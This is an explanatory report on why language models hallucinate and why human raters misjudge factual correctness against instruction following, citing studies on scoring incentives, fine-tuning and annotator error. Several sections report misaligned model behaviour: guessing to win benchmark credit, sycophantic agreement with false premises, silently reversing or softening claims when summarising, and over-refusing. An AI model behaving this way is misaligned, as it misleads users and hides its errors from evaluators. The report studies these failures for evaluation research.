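In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, an open model, three times for Kalai's birthday, telling it to respond only if it knew. It gave three different dates, all in the requested format and all wrong. An annotator who saw only one of them could not have told that the model was guessing.

Kalai and colleagues trace such guesses to two stages of development. In the first, pretraining, a model learns to imitate a large body of text. Spelling follows patterns that a model can learn, but nothing about a person predicts their birthday, so a model that has never seen the date can only produce a plausible one.

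They turn this into a bound on errors. Take a set of plausible statements, of which $V$ are the valid ones and $E$ the errors. A pretrained model gives every statement a probability, so it can double as a classifier that labels a statement valid if its probability is above $1/|E|$. Let $\text{err}_{\text{class}}$ be how often this classifier is wrong on an even mix of valid statements and random errors. The share of errors among the statements the model generates is then

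$$\text{err} \;\ge\; 2\,\text{err}_{\text{class}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

where $\delta$ measures how badly the model's probabilities match the training text, and is usually small after pretraining. For a birthday that never appeared in the text, the classifier does little better than chance, so $\text{err}_{\text{class}}$ is close to 1/2. Each person has 364 wrong dates and one right one, so $|V|/|E|$ is tiny, and the bound on the error rate comes close to 1. A related result covers facts like birthdays in general. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, the pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

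Developers then train the model further and could teach it to say "I don't know", but most tests discourage this. If a right answer scores one point and anything else scores zero, a model that is 30% sure of an answer averages 0.3 points by guessing and zero by saying "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues looked at ten popular benchmarks and found that nine, including the instruction-following benchmark IFEval, gave no credit for "I don't know".

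A penalty for errors changes the calculation. If a wrong answer costs $t/(1-t)$ points, a model with probability $p$ of being right gains from guessing only if

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t} > 0, \quad\text{which simplifies to}\quad p > t$$

With $t = 0.75$, a wrong answer costs three points, and a model that is 30% sure should decline.

The journal version of this work, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), compares two models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini has slightly higher accuracy than GPT-5-mini, so a developer choosing between them on accuracy would pick o4-mini. But o4-mini guesses and gets more than three quarters of the questions wrong, while GPT-5-mini makes far fewer errors because it often declines to answer.

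If models guess because of how developers score them, telling a model about a penalty for wrong answers might make it guess less, but the evidence conflicts. In the journal article, four leading models of late 2025 declined more SimpleQA questions as the stated threshold rose. But when the scoring was equivalent to a penalty of three or nine points, all four scored below zero, which is worse than if they had never answered. Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, told 11 models that a wrong answer would cost up to 100 points. The models typically declined less than 1% of questions in mathematics, medicine and science, while getting more than 10% wrong. The kind of question may explain some of the difference, since an unfamiliar name is probably easier to notice than a flaw in a chain of reasoning.

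Changing the reward during training had a much clearer effect. Mohamadi and colleagues trained a small model on mathematics problems with one point for a right answer, none for "I don't know" and a penalty for a wrong answer. With no penalty, the model got 11.4% of test problems wrong. A penalty of one point cut this to 6.25% and lowered the share of right answers by only about one percentage point. A penalty of ten points cut wrong answers to 2.75%, but the model declined to answer 34% of the problems and got only about 63% right.

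Models that Mohamadi and colleagues trained with moderate penalties learned to answer "I don't know" on 60% to 95% of hard logic puzzles and only 5% to 10% of easy ones. *Incentives or Ontology?* (2025), a rebuttal of Kalai and colleagues, argues that rewards can't stop a language model from guessing, because it always has to generate a continuation. But "I don't know" is also a continuation, so having to generate one doesn't force the model to guess.

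*Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) makes a narrower criticism that is harder to answer. It points out that Kalai and colleagues name both missing knowledge and the reward for answering as causes, but do not separate the two by experiment. It proposes comparing obscure but real cases with unanswerable ones, because the model knows about equally little in both but the honest answer differs. The mathematics explains why a model lacks some facts, and the training experiments show that rewards affect how it responds when it lacks them. Until an experiment separates the two causes, how much each contributes to a given model's errors remains open.

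### Going along with a false premise

When a user asks a question with a false premise, such as why water boils at a higher temperature on Everest than at sea level, a model may invent an explanation instead of correcting the premise. Training on human preferences can encourage this. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites evidence that human raters prefer responses that agree with them, so a model trained on their ratings learns to agree. *A practical risk framework for large language model use in life science* calls the result sycophancy, a systematic tendency to agree with users and avoid contradicting them. It warns that researchers who ask a model to criticise their interpretation may get agreement instead.

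Models differ widely in how often they classify species that do not exist. *Comparative assessment of large language models for microbial phenotype assignment* tested 57 models on 200 invented microbes, using a prompt that allowed "NA" for unknown species. The models classified an invented microbe in 33.6% of cases, and rates for individual models ranged from 0.5% for GPT-5 nano to 92% for Llama 3.2 3B. The full GPT-5 did so in 2.5% of cases, slightly more often than the much smaller GPT-5 nano, so size alone does not explain the range.

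The test does not show why a model went along with an invented name. The model may have deferred to the user, or it may have mistaken the name for a real microbe it knew little about and guessed. A model that called every species unknown, including real ones, would also get a perfect score, so the scores need to be read alongside results for real species.

### Training that teaches form without knowledge

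Fine-tuning a model on example answers raises the probability of every word in those answers, whether or not the model has any basis for the facts in them. An example that states an obscure date may teach the model that date, but it also teaches the model to state dates. Models trained on scientific papers could therefore learn the style of the papers faster than their content.

Abu Ahmad, Rauscher and colleagues (2026) looked for this in *Does Finetuning with Scientific Data Increase Hallucinations?*, using a benchmark called SciFactCheck. They asked 18 models to write a 200-word paragraph on each of 2,500 concepts, from engineering to the humanities, and then to give references. Seven of the models had extra training on scientific text, and the researchers compared each with the general model it was built from.

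Models and programs scored the answers. One measure, support, is based on the share of claims backed by the survey paper or encyclopedia article the concept came from. Another is based on the share of references that appear in CrossRef, a register of publications. Both run from 0 to 1. A third estimates how assertive the wording is, on a scale from 1 to 6. The table gives average scores for the general model, then for its science-tuned version.

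| Science-tuned model | Support | References | Assertiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| SciLitLLM 7B | 0.652 → 0.598 | 0.250 → 0.212 | 4.78 → 4.75 |
| SciLitLLM 14B | 0.667 → 0.604 | 0.323 → 0.278 | 4.81 → 4.79 |
| S1-Base 8B | 0.671 → 0.605 | 0.274 → 0.164 | 4.85 → 4.91 |
| S1-Base 32B | 0.660 → 0.608 | 0.373 → 0.231 | 4.83 → 4.85 |
| SciTulu 7B | 0.627 → 0.632 | 0.059 → 0.013 | 4.77 → 4.82 |
| SciTulu 70B | 0.656 → 0.655 | 0.300 → 0.177 | 4.79 → 4.80 |
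| OpenScholar 8B | 0.650 → 0.628 | 0.400 → 0.327 | 4.79 → 4.79 |

As a group, the science-tuned models were less factual and worded their claims more assertively, which can sway annotators. But SciTulu's support scores were about the same as those of its base models. OpenScholar did worse when the researchers checked claims against the survey papers but better when they used web searches (0.629 versus 0.604), probably because it can retrieve documents. SciLitLLM's wording became slightly less assertive, and OpenScholar's did not change significantly.

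Abu Ahmad and colleagues also conclude that the tuned models were less confident internally, judging by the probabilities the models gave their own words. Internal confidence fell in the four pairs with 7 or 8 billion parameters but rose in the three larger pairs. Only S1-Base 8B and SciTulu 7B became both less confident internally and significantly more assertive in wording, so the contrast between internal confidence and wording is less general than the group averages suggest.

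The support scores are unreliable. When people judged a sample of the claims, their verdicts matched the support measure 61% of the time, with a kappa of 0.05, barely better than chance. The people agreed with each other 72% of the time, with a kappa of 0.30. The check on references is much more reliable and matched a manual check on 90% of 115 citations. Reference scores fell in all seven pairs, partly because models cited less. This lowers the score because it also rewards models for giving up to five valid references. SciTulu 70B averaged 2.1 references per answer, compared with 5.1 for its base model.

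The study found a loss of factual correctness but did not rate instruction following, so it does not show that the gap between the two ratings widened. Some of the tuned models may have become worse at both. When asked for 200 words, the two SciLitLLM models wrote about 114 on average, while their base models wrote 136 and 151.

### Whether better following has to cost correctness

Su and colleagues ran an experiment that seems to show that training a model to follow instructions can directly reduce its factual accuracy. They fine-tuned one version of Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on general format instructions like those in IFEval and another on problems with scientific constraints. Both versions then answered multiple-choice questions in three subjects from the MMLU exam collection.

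| Qwen3-8B | Biology | Chemistry | Physics | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61% | 61% | 68% | 63.3% |
| Trained on format instructions | 43% | 37% | 61% | 47.0% |
| Trained on scientific constraints | 67% | 58% | 76% | 67.0% |

Su and colleagues do not report how well the format-trained model followed instructions, so we can't tell from this experiment whether it got better at this in exchange for the loss in the second row.

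The format-trained model's lower scores may not reflect lost knowledge either. One example question asked for the approximate gravitational force of the Earth on the Moon. The model used the right formula and calculated about $2 \times 10^{20}$ newtons, but then chose $10^{9}$ even though $10^{19}$, a much closer value, was also an option. An evaluator who saw only the chosen letter would conclude that the model did not know the physics.

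Labels in the same example suggest that the training data for both trained versions also included 750 exam questions and only 50 instruction items. If so, a model trained on the exam questions alone would be a fairer baseline, but the paper gives no average for such a model. The whole-number scores suggest only about 100 questions per subject, so chance could explain the gain of 3.7 points, but probably not the fall of 16.3.

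The version trained on scientific constraints is more informative because Su and colleagues measured both correctness and instruction following. On their own test, it solved 30.2% of problems, up from the original model's 24.3%, and met every constraint in 3.1%, up from 2.1%. Its IFEval score rose from 80.4% to 81.7%. A further stage of reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that pass the checks, raised full compliance to 7.0% and IFEval to 83.2%. The share of problems solved after this stage is 31.7% in the main results but 25.7% in an appendix, both higher than the original model's share.

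One model improved at both instruction following and factual correctness, so a trade-off between them is not inevitable. The gains in compliance were small and started from a rate near zero, so the experiment is weak evidence about strong models. Still, it gives no reason to think that a developer must accept more false answers to get better-formatted ones. The content of the training examples seems to matter more.

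A model with fixed knowledge faces a trade-off when it is uncertain. It can attempt an answer, which may be false, or decline, which fails the request. Penalties like those in Mohamadi and colleagues' training change how often it does each. Teaching the model more, or letting it look things up, makes this trade-off less frequent.

### Caution and drift

Kalai was born in autumn, so if a model were asked for the day and month of his birth, the reply "Sometime in autumn" would be correct but wouldn't follow the instruction. Training that penalizes false statements without requiring a useful answer encourages replies like this, because a vague claim is more likely to be true than a precise one.

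With a severe enough penalty, a model may stop answering altogether. When Mohamadi and colleagues set the penalty at 20 points on logic puzzles, their model learned to decline every one. With a penalty of ten points, the model declined 97% of the easy puzzles early in training, but later declined only about 10% of them while still avoiding the hard ones. An evaluator who tested it at that early stage would have badly underestimated what it could do.

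Other answers follow the request at first but stop following it later. As an answer grows longer, the original instruction makes up a smaller share of the text the model is continuing. This may be one reason models often omit a required unit check or assumption after solving a problem correctly.

Habits from chat can also make a model fail to follow instructions. Su and colleagues used the 541 prompts in IFEval to compare the original Qwen3-8B with the version trained by reinforcement learning. One prompt asked for an advertisement entirely in JSON, a format for data that programs read. The original model added an introduction, which made the output invalid. Another prompt asked for a blog post of under 300 words, and the original model wrote well over that. It had no trouble with the content of either task.

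The version trained for discipline passed 48 prompts that the original had failed. Since the total rose only from 435 to 450, it must also have failed 33 that the original had passed. The total does not show these new failures, which is a reason to look at individual answers as well.

Drift can also turn a right answer into a wrong one. On the question about the Moon, a version of the model apparently trained only on exam questions began with "Answer: C", which was correct. It then repeated itself and produced unrelated text, and the final option extracted from its output was A.

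### Beliefs that override a source

Suppose a user asks what boiling point the imaginary climbing guide gives for the summit. The guide gives 341 K, but the model replies "345 K". That is the right temperature, so the reply passes the test for factual correctness, but it fails the test for instruction following because the user asked for the guide's figure. If the model had written "The guide gives 345 K", it would have failed both tests, because that claim about the guide is false.

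Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Unfaithfulness*, measured how often models do this when they summarise documents. They wrote 940 pairs of documents in the style of institutional reports. The two documents in a pair were identical except for the central claim, which agreed with what models generally believe in one and conflicted with it in the other. A summary counted as faithful if it reported the claim unchanged, with or without a separate note of disagreement. The FaithGap is

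$$\text{FaithGap} = \text{faithful rate}_{\text{agreeing}} - \text{faithful rate}_{\text{conflicting}}$$

A model that reports every claim equally well, whether or not it agrees, has a FaithGap of zero. Because the documents differ only in the claim, a general weakness at summarising can't explain a positive gap. FaithGap compares results on two kinds of document, so it is different from the gap between the following and correctness rates.

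All 22 model versions had a positive FaithGap when asked directly for a summary, ranging from 3.8 to 32.3 percentage points. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the largest, faithfully summarizing 99.0% of the agreeing documents and 66.7% of the conflicting ones. Within the Llama 3.1 family, the gap was 7.2 points for the 8-billion-parameter model and 26.1 for the 70-billion-parameter one. Gaps were close to zero for political and moral questions and for open questions in science, where models have no strong prior. A model judge, Qwen-2.5 32B, rated the summaries, with a reported kappa of 0.952 for whether they were faithful.

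Models with similar gaps behaved very differently on documents with unsafe or socially sensitive claims. Claude Sonnet refused to summarise 46.6% of the conflicting documents and silently reversed the claim in 1.3%, while a 70-billion-parameter version of Tulu 3 silently reversed the claim in 46.9%. Users can easily spot a refusal, but a silent reversal looks like a proper summary, and an annotator will miss it without comparing it with the document.

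Zahraei and colleagues measured the gap at different stages of training, using saved versions of several models. It was small after models had learned from example answers and grew sharply during direct preference optimization (DPO), in which a model learns from pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected. For the large Tulu 3 model, it grew from 4.2 to 31.2 points. They suspect that faithful summaries of harmful claims are marked as bad answers in the preference pairs. The reward model from the same project only partly supports this. It still scored faithful summaries higher in 78.6% of pairs for safety-related documents, compared with 97.4% for subjective topics, so the training signal for faithfulness was weaker on safety-related documents but not reversed.

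Two experiments give better evidence about the cause. Leaving safety examples out of the training data raised faithfulness on safety-related documents by 7.5 points after DPO, but reduced the overall FaithGap only from 21.8 to 20.2. Rebuilding the preference pairs so that faithful summaries of conflicting documents were the preferred answers reduced the gap from 21.6 to 10.7. The choice of preferred answers therefore accounts for a good part of the problem, and removing safety training would be a poor remedy.

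Telling models to be faithful helped most of the 15 tested but made five worse. Without that instruction, Gemma 3 12B often reported a claim and then added a separate disclaimer, which counted as faithful. The instruction forbade adding any opinion, and the model's faithfulness on sensitive social and safety topics fell by 26.3 points.

Silent reversals may also be less common outside these artificial documents. Seven models wrote 4,592 summaries of 328 real posts containing health misinformation, and only two summaries reversed a post's claim. When asked directly, the models gave unfaithful summaries 37% to 46% of the time, but most of these softened the claim, for instance by writing that the author "alleges" something the post stated as fact.

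### Checks that tell the causes apart

An evaluator can narrow down the cause of a failure by changing one thing about the request and asking again. This could be done with answer B, "About 373 K, assuming an air pressure of 337 hPa".

| Change to the request | If the answer is now right | If it is still wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the constraints: "At what temperature does water boil on the summit of Everest?" | The constraints interfered | The fault lies in knowledge or reasoning |
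| Ask for the bare fact: "At what temperature does water boil at 337 hPa?" | The model knows the fact but did not apply it to Everest | The model lacks the fact or learned it wrongly |
| Supply the source: add the relevant lines of the steam tables | The model lacked the fact or could not recall it | The model misread the source or kept to its own belief |

If the model still answers 373 K when given the steam tables, the evaluator can use Zahraei and colleagues' method and supply two versions of the passage, one that agrees with the model's answer and one that does not. A model that accurately reports only the agreeing version is favoring its own answer over the passage. If it gets both wrong, it probably has trouble reading the table.

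Asking about a false premise separately helps show why a model accepted it. For example, a tester could ask, "Does water boil at a higher or lower temperature on Everest than at sea level?" If the model answers "lower" but invents a reason when a user assumes "higher", it can produce the correct fact and was following the user's assumption. If it answers "higher" both times, it has the fact wrong, and training it to contradict users will not help.

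Answer C, "About 72 °C", already has the fact right, so the evaluator can do the opposite and restore the constraints one at a time. If the model can give the temperature in kelvin and can state the pressure, but drops one when asked for both, it has trouble meeting several requirements at once. If it never states a pressure, even when that is the only requirement, it may lack the figure or misinterpret the instruction. A reply that stays vague without any constraints suggests caution, and the evaluator can then ask for a best guess.

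Resampling means asking the same question several times with random variation switched on, so that the answers can differ. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* treats incompatible answers as a sign that the model has no stable belief, as with Kalai's three birthdays. If the model gives 373 K every time, it has more likely learned an error or is answering for sea level. Similarly, a unit missing from one answer in ten is a lapse, while one that is always missing suggests a habit or a misunderstanding.

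Resampling can mislead because a model may repeat the same false answer, or may sometimes be right even when its answers vary. In their journal article, Kalai and colleagues had four models answer each question twice and decline if the two answers disagreed. This reduced wrong answers for every model, but it also discarded some right ones.

One changed answer proves little, because almost any rewording of a prompt will change some answers by chance. It is better to run each check on a batch of answers that were originally wrong and a batch that were originally right. If removing the constraints corrects 40 of 100 wrong answers and makes 5 of 100 right answers wrong, the constraints were probably causing many of the errors. If it corrects 10 and makes 10 wrong, the evaluator should look for another cause.

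## Why annotators misjudge one quality more than the other

Annotators sometimes misjudge whether an answer follows instructions or is correct, and an evaluator who looks for the cause of that error in the model won't find it there. If annotators report that a model follows instructions in 88% of its answers and is correct in 73%, a developer would naturally conclude that the model understands requests better than it knows facts. That conclusion rests on four premises.

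1. The two ratings measure different things.
2. Annotators keep them apart, so a failure on one does not affect the rating of the other.
3. Annotators detect both kinds of failure equally well.
4. The requests and any reference answers are sound.

There is evidence against all four, and most of it concerns the third.

### Scores that overlap by definition

NVIDIA's HelpSteer datasets contain separate human scores for several qualities of the same answer. For *HelpSteer* (2023), about 200 annotators scored 37,120 answers for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) used about 1,000 annotators to score 21,362 answers for the same qualities, with at least three people scoring each answer from 0 to 4. Answers "completely aligned with the spirit" of the prompt received the top score for helpfulness, which is close to instruction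 following.

The correlation between helpfulness and correctness was 0.85 in the first dataset and 0.94 in the second. At 0.94, either score accounts for 89% of the variation in the other, so the two scores diverge little.

Much of this overlap comes from the guidelines. The correctness score also covers completeness, so an answer loses marks if it leaves out necessary details. An answer that attempts the wrong task gets 0, even if everything in it is true. One failure can therefore lower both scores, which narrows the gap between them.

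Wang and colleagues suggest that the correlation rose because nearly all the newer answers were coherent, so factual accuracy mattered more to how helpful they seemed. The rise could also have statistical causes. Averaging several people's scores removes some random error, which usually strengthens a correlation, and the newer scores were more spread out. The rise is therefore poor evidence that annotators got worse at telling the two qualities apart.

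The guidelines do separate the two qualities in places. In one example, a user asks whether a paragraph about a song contains any religious comments, "Yes or No". The reply "No" gets 4 for both correctness and helpfulness, while "There are no religious comments in the paragraph" gets 4 for correctness and 3 for helpfulness. Annotators also had separate checkboxes for incorrect information and missing key information. Those boxes are more useful for measuring a gap than the correctness score, which combines both problems.

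### Impressions that spread between ratings

Annotators may mix up two qualities even when their definitions are distinct. Psychologists call this the halo effect, in which a general impression of something influences the rating of each separate quality.

In a 2023 study, Hosking and colleagues tested whether crowdworkers judge factuality separately from relevance. The crowdworkers marked ten kinds of error in 900 outputs, some of which were decoys that a model had written for a different prompt from the one shown. The mismatch made the decoys irrelevant but no less true, and the instructions explicitly told the crowdworkers to mark a correct but irrelevant response as acceptable on factuality. They still marked the decoys as less factual and more likely to contradict themselves, though they did not penalise the decoys for repetition, refusal or formatting.

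Hosking and colleagues suspect that annotators form an early opinion of a response and then expect to find errors in it. In their data, checking for errors also influenced the overall score, which matched the errors more closely when people checked for them first than when they gave only an overall score.

How the impression changes the gap depends on which answers it affects. In the earlier example of 200 answers, 60 follow the instruction but are false, 10 are correct but break the instruction, and the gap is 25 points. If annotators mark five of those 10 correct answers as false because they broke the instruction, the gap rises to 27.5 points. If annotators also accept 30 of the 60 false answers as correct because those answers respond so well to the request, the gap falls to 12.5 points. The decoys demonstrate only the first error. The second is plausible and would usually matter more,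 because models produce many answers that look right but are wrong.

*HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) offers some counter-evidence. Annotators wrote down why they preferred one answer to another, and a language model sorted their reasons. Only 5.9% mentioned style, which may mean that guidance to focus on substance had worked. But people do not always notice what swayed them or write it down.

### Confident wording and missed errors

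Hosking and colleagues found that their crowdworkers agreed with each other least about factual errors. Low agreement does not show which way people err, so the researchers ran a second experiment to compare crowdworkers' ratings with more careful ones.

The researchers added hidden instructions to the prompts so that models would write in different styles, including cautious and assertive. Crowdworkers then marked errors in the outputs, and the researchers annotated a subset themselves. The table gives the percentage of outputs in which each group found an error, excluding refusals.

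| Style | Factual errors: crowd | Factual errors: researchers | Relevance: crowd | Relevance: researchers | Formatting: crowd | Formatting: researchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 4.3 | 20.3 | 6.3 | 10.2 | 3.2 | 0.0 |
| Cautious | 7.1 | 12.5 | 14.6 | 14.6 | 9.0 | 4.2 |
| Assertive | 2.2 | 24.6 | 3.9 | 5.3 | 2.0 | 0.0 |

Even if every error the crowdworkers marked was real, they caught only about one in five factual errors in ordinary answers and one in eleven in assertive ones. They did far better on relevance, and they reported more formatting errors than the researchers did. This is the most direct evidence that annotators don't detect factual errors and failures to follow instructions equally well. It also shows that confident wording widens the gap.

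The researchers' figures are rough because, judging by the percentages, they come from only about 50 to 60 answers per style. That sample is too small to establish that assertive answers contained more errors than ordinary ones, but large enough to show that the crowdworkers missed most of the factual errors. The researchers also knew what they were testing and did not consider their own ratings strictly unbiased.

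Lack of time may explain many of the misses. The crowdworkers earned 60 pence for checking a pair of outputs, and median pay across the experiments was over £13 an hour, which works out at under three minutes per pair. Their instructions were to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google, but three minutes is not long to do that for two answers and also check for several other kinds of error.

Assertiveness also correlated with overall quality scores, at 0.68. People may have liked the assertive answers because they sounded confident, or better answers may have come across as more assertive. If the first explanation is right, training on such preferences could make a model more assertive and its errors harder to spot. Its measured correctness would then rise without any change in its knowledge. Hosking and colleagues found preliminary signs of this in Llama 2, which was more assertive than the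 model Command at the same level of perceived quality. The two models also differed in other ways, so the comparison does not isolate the cause.

All of these models are now obsolete, so the study is useful mainly for what it found about people.

### Long answers with false claims

For *Style Over Substance* (2025), Wu and Aji had GPT-4 answer 40 general questions in twelve ways, varying the length, the number of factual errors and the quality of the English. They planted the errors, so they knew which answers were false. One answer with major errors recommended treating stress with ten cups of coffee a day and "Floga", a combination of flute-playing and yoga. The answers date from 2023.

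The study had 377 crowdworkers compare pairs of answers, and 20 people with at least a master's degree compare a sample of 200 pairs. In one version, people chose the better answer overall, and in another they rated accuracy separately from helpfulness and language. The researchers turned these judgments into Elo ratings, a system from chess, with each type of answer starting at 1000. A type of answer rated 100 points above another should win about 64% of comparisons, counting a tie as half a win.

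| Answer | Overall: crowd | Overall: experts | Accuracy: crowd | Accuracy: experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, about 100 words | 1091 | 1162 | 1056 | 1180 |
| Correct, about 50 words | 970 | 1029 | 963 | 1040 |
| Several major errors, about 100 words | 1025 | 892 | 1030 | 963 |
| Several major errors, about 50 words | 937 | 832 | 955 | 787 |

The crowdworkers rated long answers with several major errors above short correct ones, while the experts did the reverse. Asking the crowdworkers about accuracy separately barely helped. Their ratings of 963 for correct short answers and 955 for short answers with errors imply that the correct one would win about 51% of the time, compared with 81% under the experts' ratings.

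The crowdworkers were not much better at noticing bad grammar than factual errors, so their trouble was not specific to facts. The study is therefore stronger evidence that hurried annotators make few distinctions of any kind, and can let length outweigh truth, than that they favour either instruction following or factual correctness.

Wu and Aji also found something like a halo effect in a model judge. When GPT-4 rated accuracy alone, it rated short correct answers above long ones with a minor factual error (1158 to 1120). When it rated accuracy, helpfulness and language together, it gave the long answers the higher accuracy rating (1221 to 1146).

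### One false sentence among many

Length causes a different problem when annotators give a long answer a single verdict. They may pass an answer that is mostly right, even though one false claim fails the whole answer under the strict rule.

Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026), in *Averaging Bias*, looked for this habit in four collections of summaries that people had labelled as faithful or unfaithful to a document. Five model judges each rated every sentence separately. The researchers then tested whether the human label for a whole summary correlated better with the lowest sentence rating, as the strict rule requires, or with the average. In two collections, it correlated better with the average whichever judge's ratings were used. In the other two, this was true for three of the five judges.

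The judges could have been wrong, so an annotator reviewed a sample of summaries that people had called faithful but in which all five judges had flagged a sentence. Of 78 flagged sentences, 61 were unfaithful. These labels concern support from a document, but someone checking facts must also examine every sentence and can take the same shortcut. Annotators could also overlook one broken constraint among ten. But a long answer usually contains many more claims than the request contains constraints, so the shortcut probably inflates the correctness rate more than the instruction-following rate.

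People do better when they check one claim at a time and can search the web. For *Truth in Contrast* (2026), two of the researchers checked 109 English claims from model-written biographies and agreed on 88.1% of them, with a kappa of 0.73. A GPT-5.6 model acting as a judge agreed with the human labels on 75.7%. Even at 88.1% agreement per claim, two annotators would agree on every claim in a twelve-claim answer only 22% of the time, assuming their disagreements were independent.

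### Citations that reassure

An answer with citations can look reliable even if the citations don't support it. In *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023) had 34 annotators rate answers from four AI search engines to 1,450 queries. The annotators rated how helpful and informative each answer seemed, from 1 to 5, before checking its citations. These ratings averaged 4.50, but on average the citations fully supported only 51.5% of sentences.

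Across the four systems, perceived usefulness correlated at −0.96 with citation precision, the share of citations that supported the sentences they were attached to. Bing Chat had the highest precision (89.5%) and the lowest usefulness rating (4.34), while YouChat had the lowest precision (63.6%) and the highest rating (4.62). However, the correlation comes from only four data points, and the usefulness ratings all lie within 0.3 of each other.

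The study by Liu and colleagues is also weak evidence that annotators were fooled. Bing Chat often copied closely from web pages, which made its sentences easy to support but sometimes irrelevant. When asked whether cooperation or competition guides the evolution of society, it repeated statements about biological evolution. Annotators were right to find that unhelpful. Liu and colleagues note that a supported statement may still be false, so the study did not measure factual correctness.

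Newer studies of users' votes between answers suggest that the effect of citations depends on the setting. In *Search Arena* (2025), irrelevant citations raised an answer's chance of winning almost as much as supporting ones, with weights of 0.27 and 0.29 in the statistical model. In *SciArena* (2025), which covers questions about scientific literature, users clearly preferred relevant and correctly attributed citations, and they favoured long answers less. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) reports that SciArena's voters preferred a wider variety of citations but fewer in total, though both effects were only a few percentage points. All three analyses measure which answers people prefer, not how often they mistake a false answer for a true one.

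### What scientists check without being asked

Experts can avoid some of these mistakes, especially when they know the material well. In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors*, Martin-Boyle, Humphreys and colleagues (2026) studied scientists who judged answers about their own papers. The researchers identified 20 error patterns in seven categories from 68 questions and answers. The table adds the rating that each example would mainly affect under this report's definitions.

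| Category | Example | Rating affected |
|---|---|---|
| Incorrect answer | Reports differences of up to 16% when the source gives 1–14% | Correctness |
| Hallucination | Expands "BVI" as "Boundary Value Problem" instead of "Blade Vortex Interaction" | Correctness |
| Incomplete answer | Lists four microphone tests but leaves out the conditions that make them meaningful | Following |
| Question interpretation | Describes what diffractive optics do when asked how they are made | Following |
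| Synthesis issue | Credits a technique from one paper to the experiments in another | Correctness |
| Formatting issue | Buries a simple answer in unrequested background | Following, if the extra text gets in the way |
| System failure | Claims that a paper does not state something that is its main subject | Both |

The scientist who had asked about optics said of the answer, "None of it's wrong. But it's not the question that was asked." Under the HelpSteer2 guidelines, an annotator could rate this true answer 0 for correctness because it attempts the wrong task.

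The researchers then asked ten other scientists to write questions about their own papers and comment aloud on the answers. All ten noticed places where the model had misinterpreted a paper, and eight noticed that it had misunderstood a question. But only one set out to check whether the citations were correct. When the scientists later worked through a checklist of 34 questions, eight identified invented citation details.

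The scientists readily found false statements about their own research but missed details they had not thought to check, which complicates the idea that people are simply worse at judging facts. Martin-Boyle and colleagues suggest that the scientists missed these details because they did not know models commonly invent citations, and because looking up references takes time.

The counts are of scientists, not the share of errors they caught, so they don't give a detection rate. The checklist also gave everyone a second look at the answers, which may have helped by itself. The model was Mixtral 8x7B, which is small and now dated, so current models may invent citations less often, but people who don't expect the problem would be no more likely to look for it.

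### Faulty questions and references

Sometimes the question is at fault. One of the scientists who helped develop the list asked about "the most influential sources", meaning the earlier work the author relied on most. The model wrote about sources from other disciplines, and the team recorded this as answering a different question. An annotator who had not written the question might have blamed the wording instead. One scientist in the later group wondered whether an unexpected answer was partly due to "the way I asked it". Several scientists also asked for outside knowledge, although the system had instructions to use only the supplied papers, so the model had to break one instruction or the other.

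Unclear requests also caused problems in HelpSteer2. Agreement on helpfulness started at a weighted kappa of 0.47 and rose to 0.71 after Wang and colleagues clarified how to rate difficult cases, such as answers to unclear prompts, and removed unreliable annotators. Further filtering raised it to 0.79, but that figure covers only the annotations they kept, about half of the total.

Reference answers can be wrong too. In Hosking and colleagues' first experiment, crowdworkers also rated reference answers written by people, such as professional summaries and how-to guides. They reported factual errors in 8.3% of these, a higher rate than for any of the four models. Some of the reported errors may have been real, and others true details that the crowdworkers could not confirm.

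Bad requests tend to lower the instruction-following rate and narrow its lead over the correctness rate, while bad reference answers tend to lower the correctness rate and widen that lead. If wrong references cause annotators to reject 5% of correct answers, a model that is right 60% of the time will score 57%, and one that is right 98% of the time will score about 93%. About 70% of the second model's apparent errors will be mistakes in the references. Evaluators therefore need to check the reference answers more carefully when the model is better.

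### How unequal detection changes the gap

Suppose a model produces 1,000 answers, of which 900 follow the instruction and 600 are correct. The true gap between the two rates is 30 percentage points. Annotators catch 90% of the answers that don't follow the instruction but only 60% of the incorrect answers. They also wrongly fault 3% of the answers that follow the instruction and 5% of the correct answers.

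| | Good answers passed | Bad answers passed | Observed rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following | 873 of 900 | 10 of 100 | 88.3% |
| Correctness | 570 of 600 | 160 of 400 | 73.0% |

In the rounded figures from the start of this section, the observed gap is 15.3 points, about half the true gap, mostly because annotators marked 160 false answers correct. A developer who took the observed gap at face value would badly underestimate how often the model was wrong.

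To put this in general terms, let $\theta$ be the true rate for one quality, $q_1$ the chance that an annotator passes a good answer, and $q_0$ the chance that an annotator fails a bad one. The observed rate $p$ is

$$p = \theta q_1 + (1-\theta)(1-q_0)$$

If $q_1$ and $q_0$ are the same for both qualities, the true rates $\theta_I$ for following and $\theta_F$ for correctness give an observed gap of

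$$p_I - p_F = (q_0 + q_1 - 1)(\theta_I - \theta_F)$$

The factor in front is Youden's $J$, which is 1 for a perfect annotator and 0 for one who guesses. So even when annotators detect both kinds of failure equally well, their errors shrink the gap, but any annotator who does better than chance will get its sign right.

Unequal detection can also give the gap the wrong sign. If both true rates were 80%, the annotators in the example would report 79.6% for following and 84.0% for correctness, a gap of −4.4 points where none exists. Unequal detection can also widen a gap. If the annotators were instead strict about facts, they might catch 90% of false answers but also fail 25% of correct ones because they could not confirm them. They would then report a correctness rate of 49% for the original model, and a gap of 39 points.

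### Correcting for rating errors

Evaluators can reverse these distortions if they know how often annotators make mistakes. Solving the first equation for the true rate gives the Rogan–Gladen estimator, named after the two researchers who published it in 1978:

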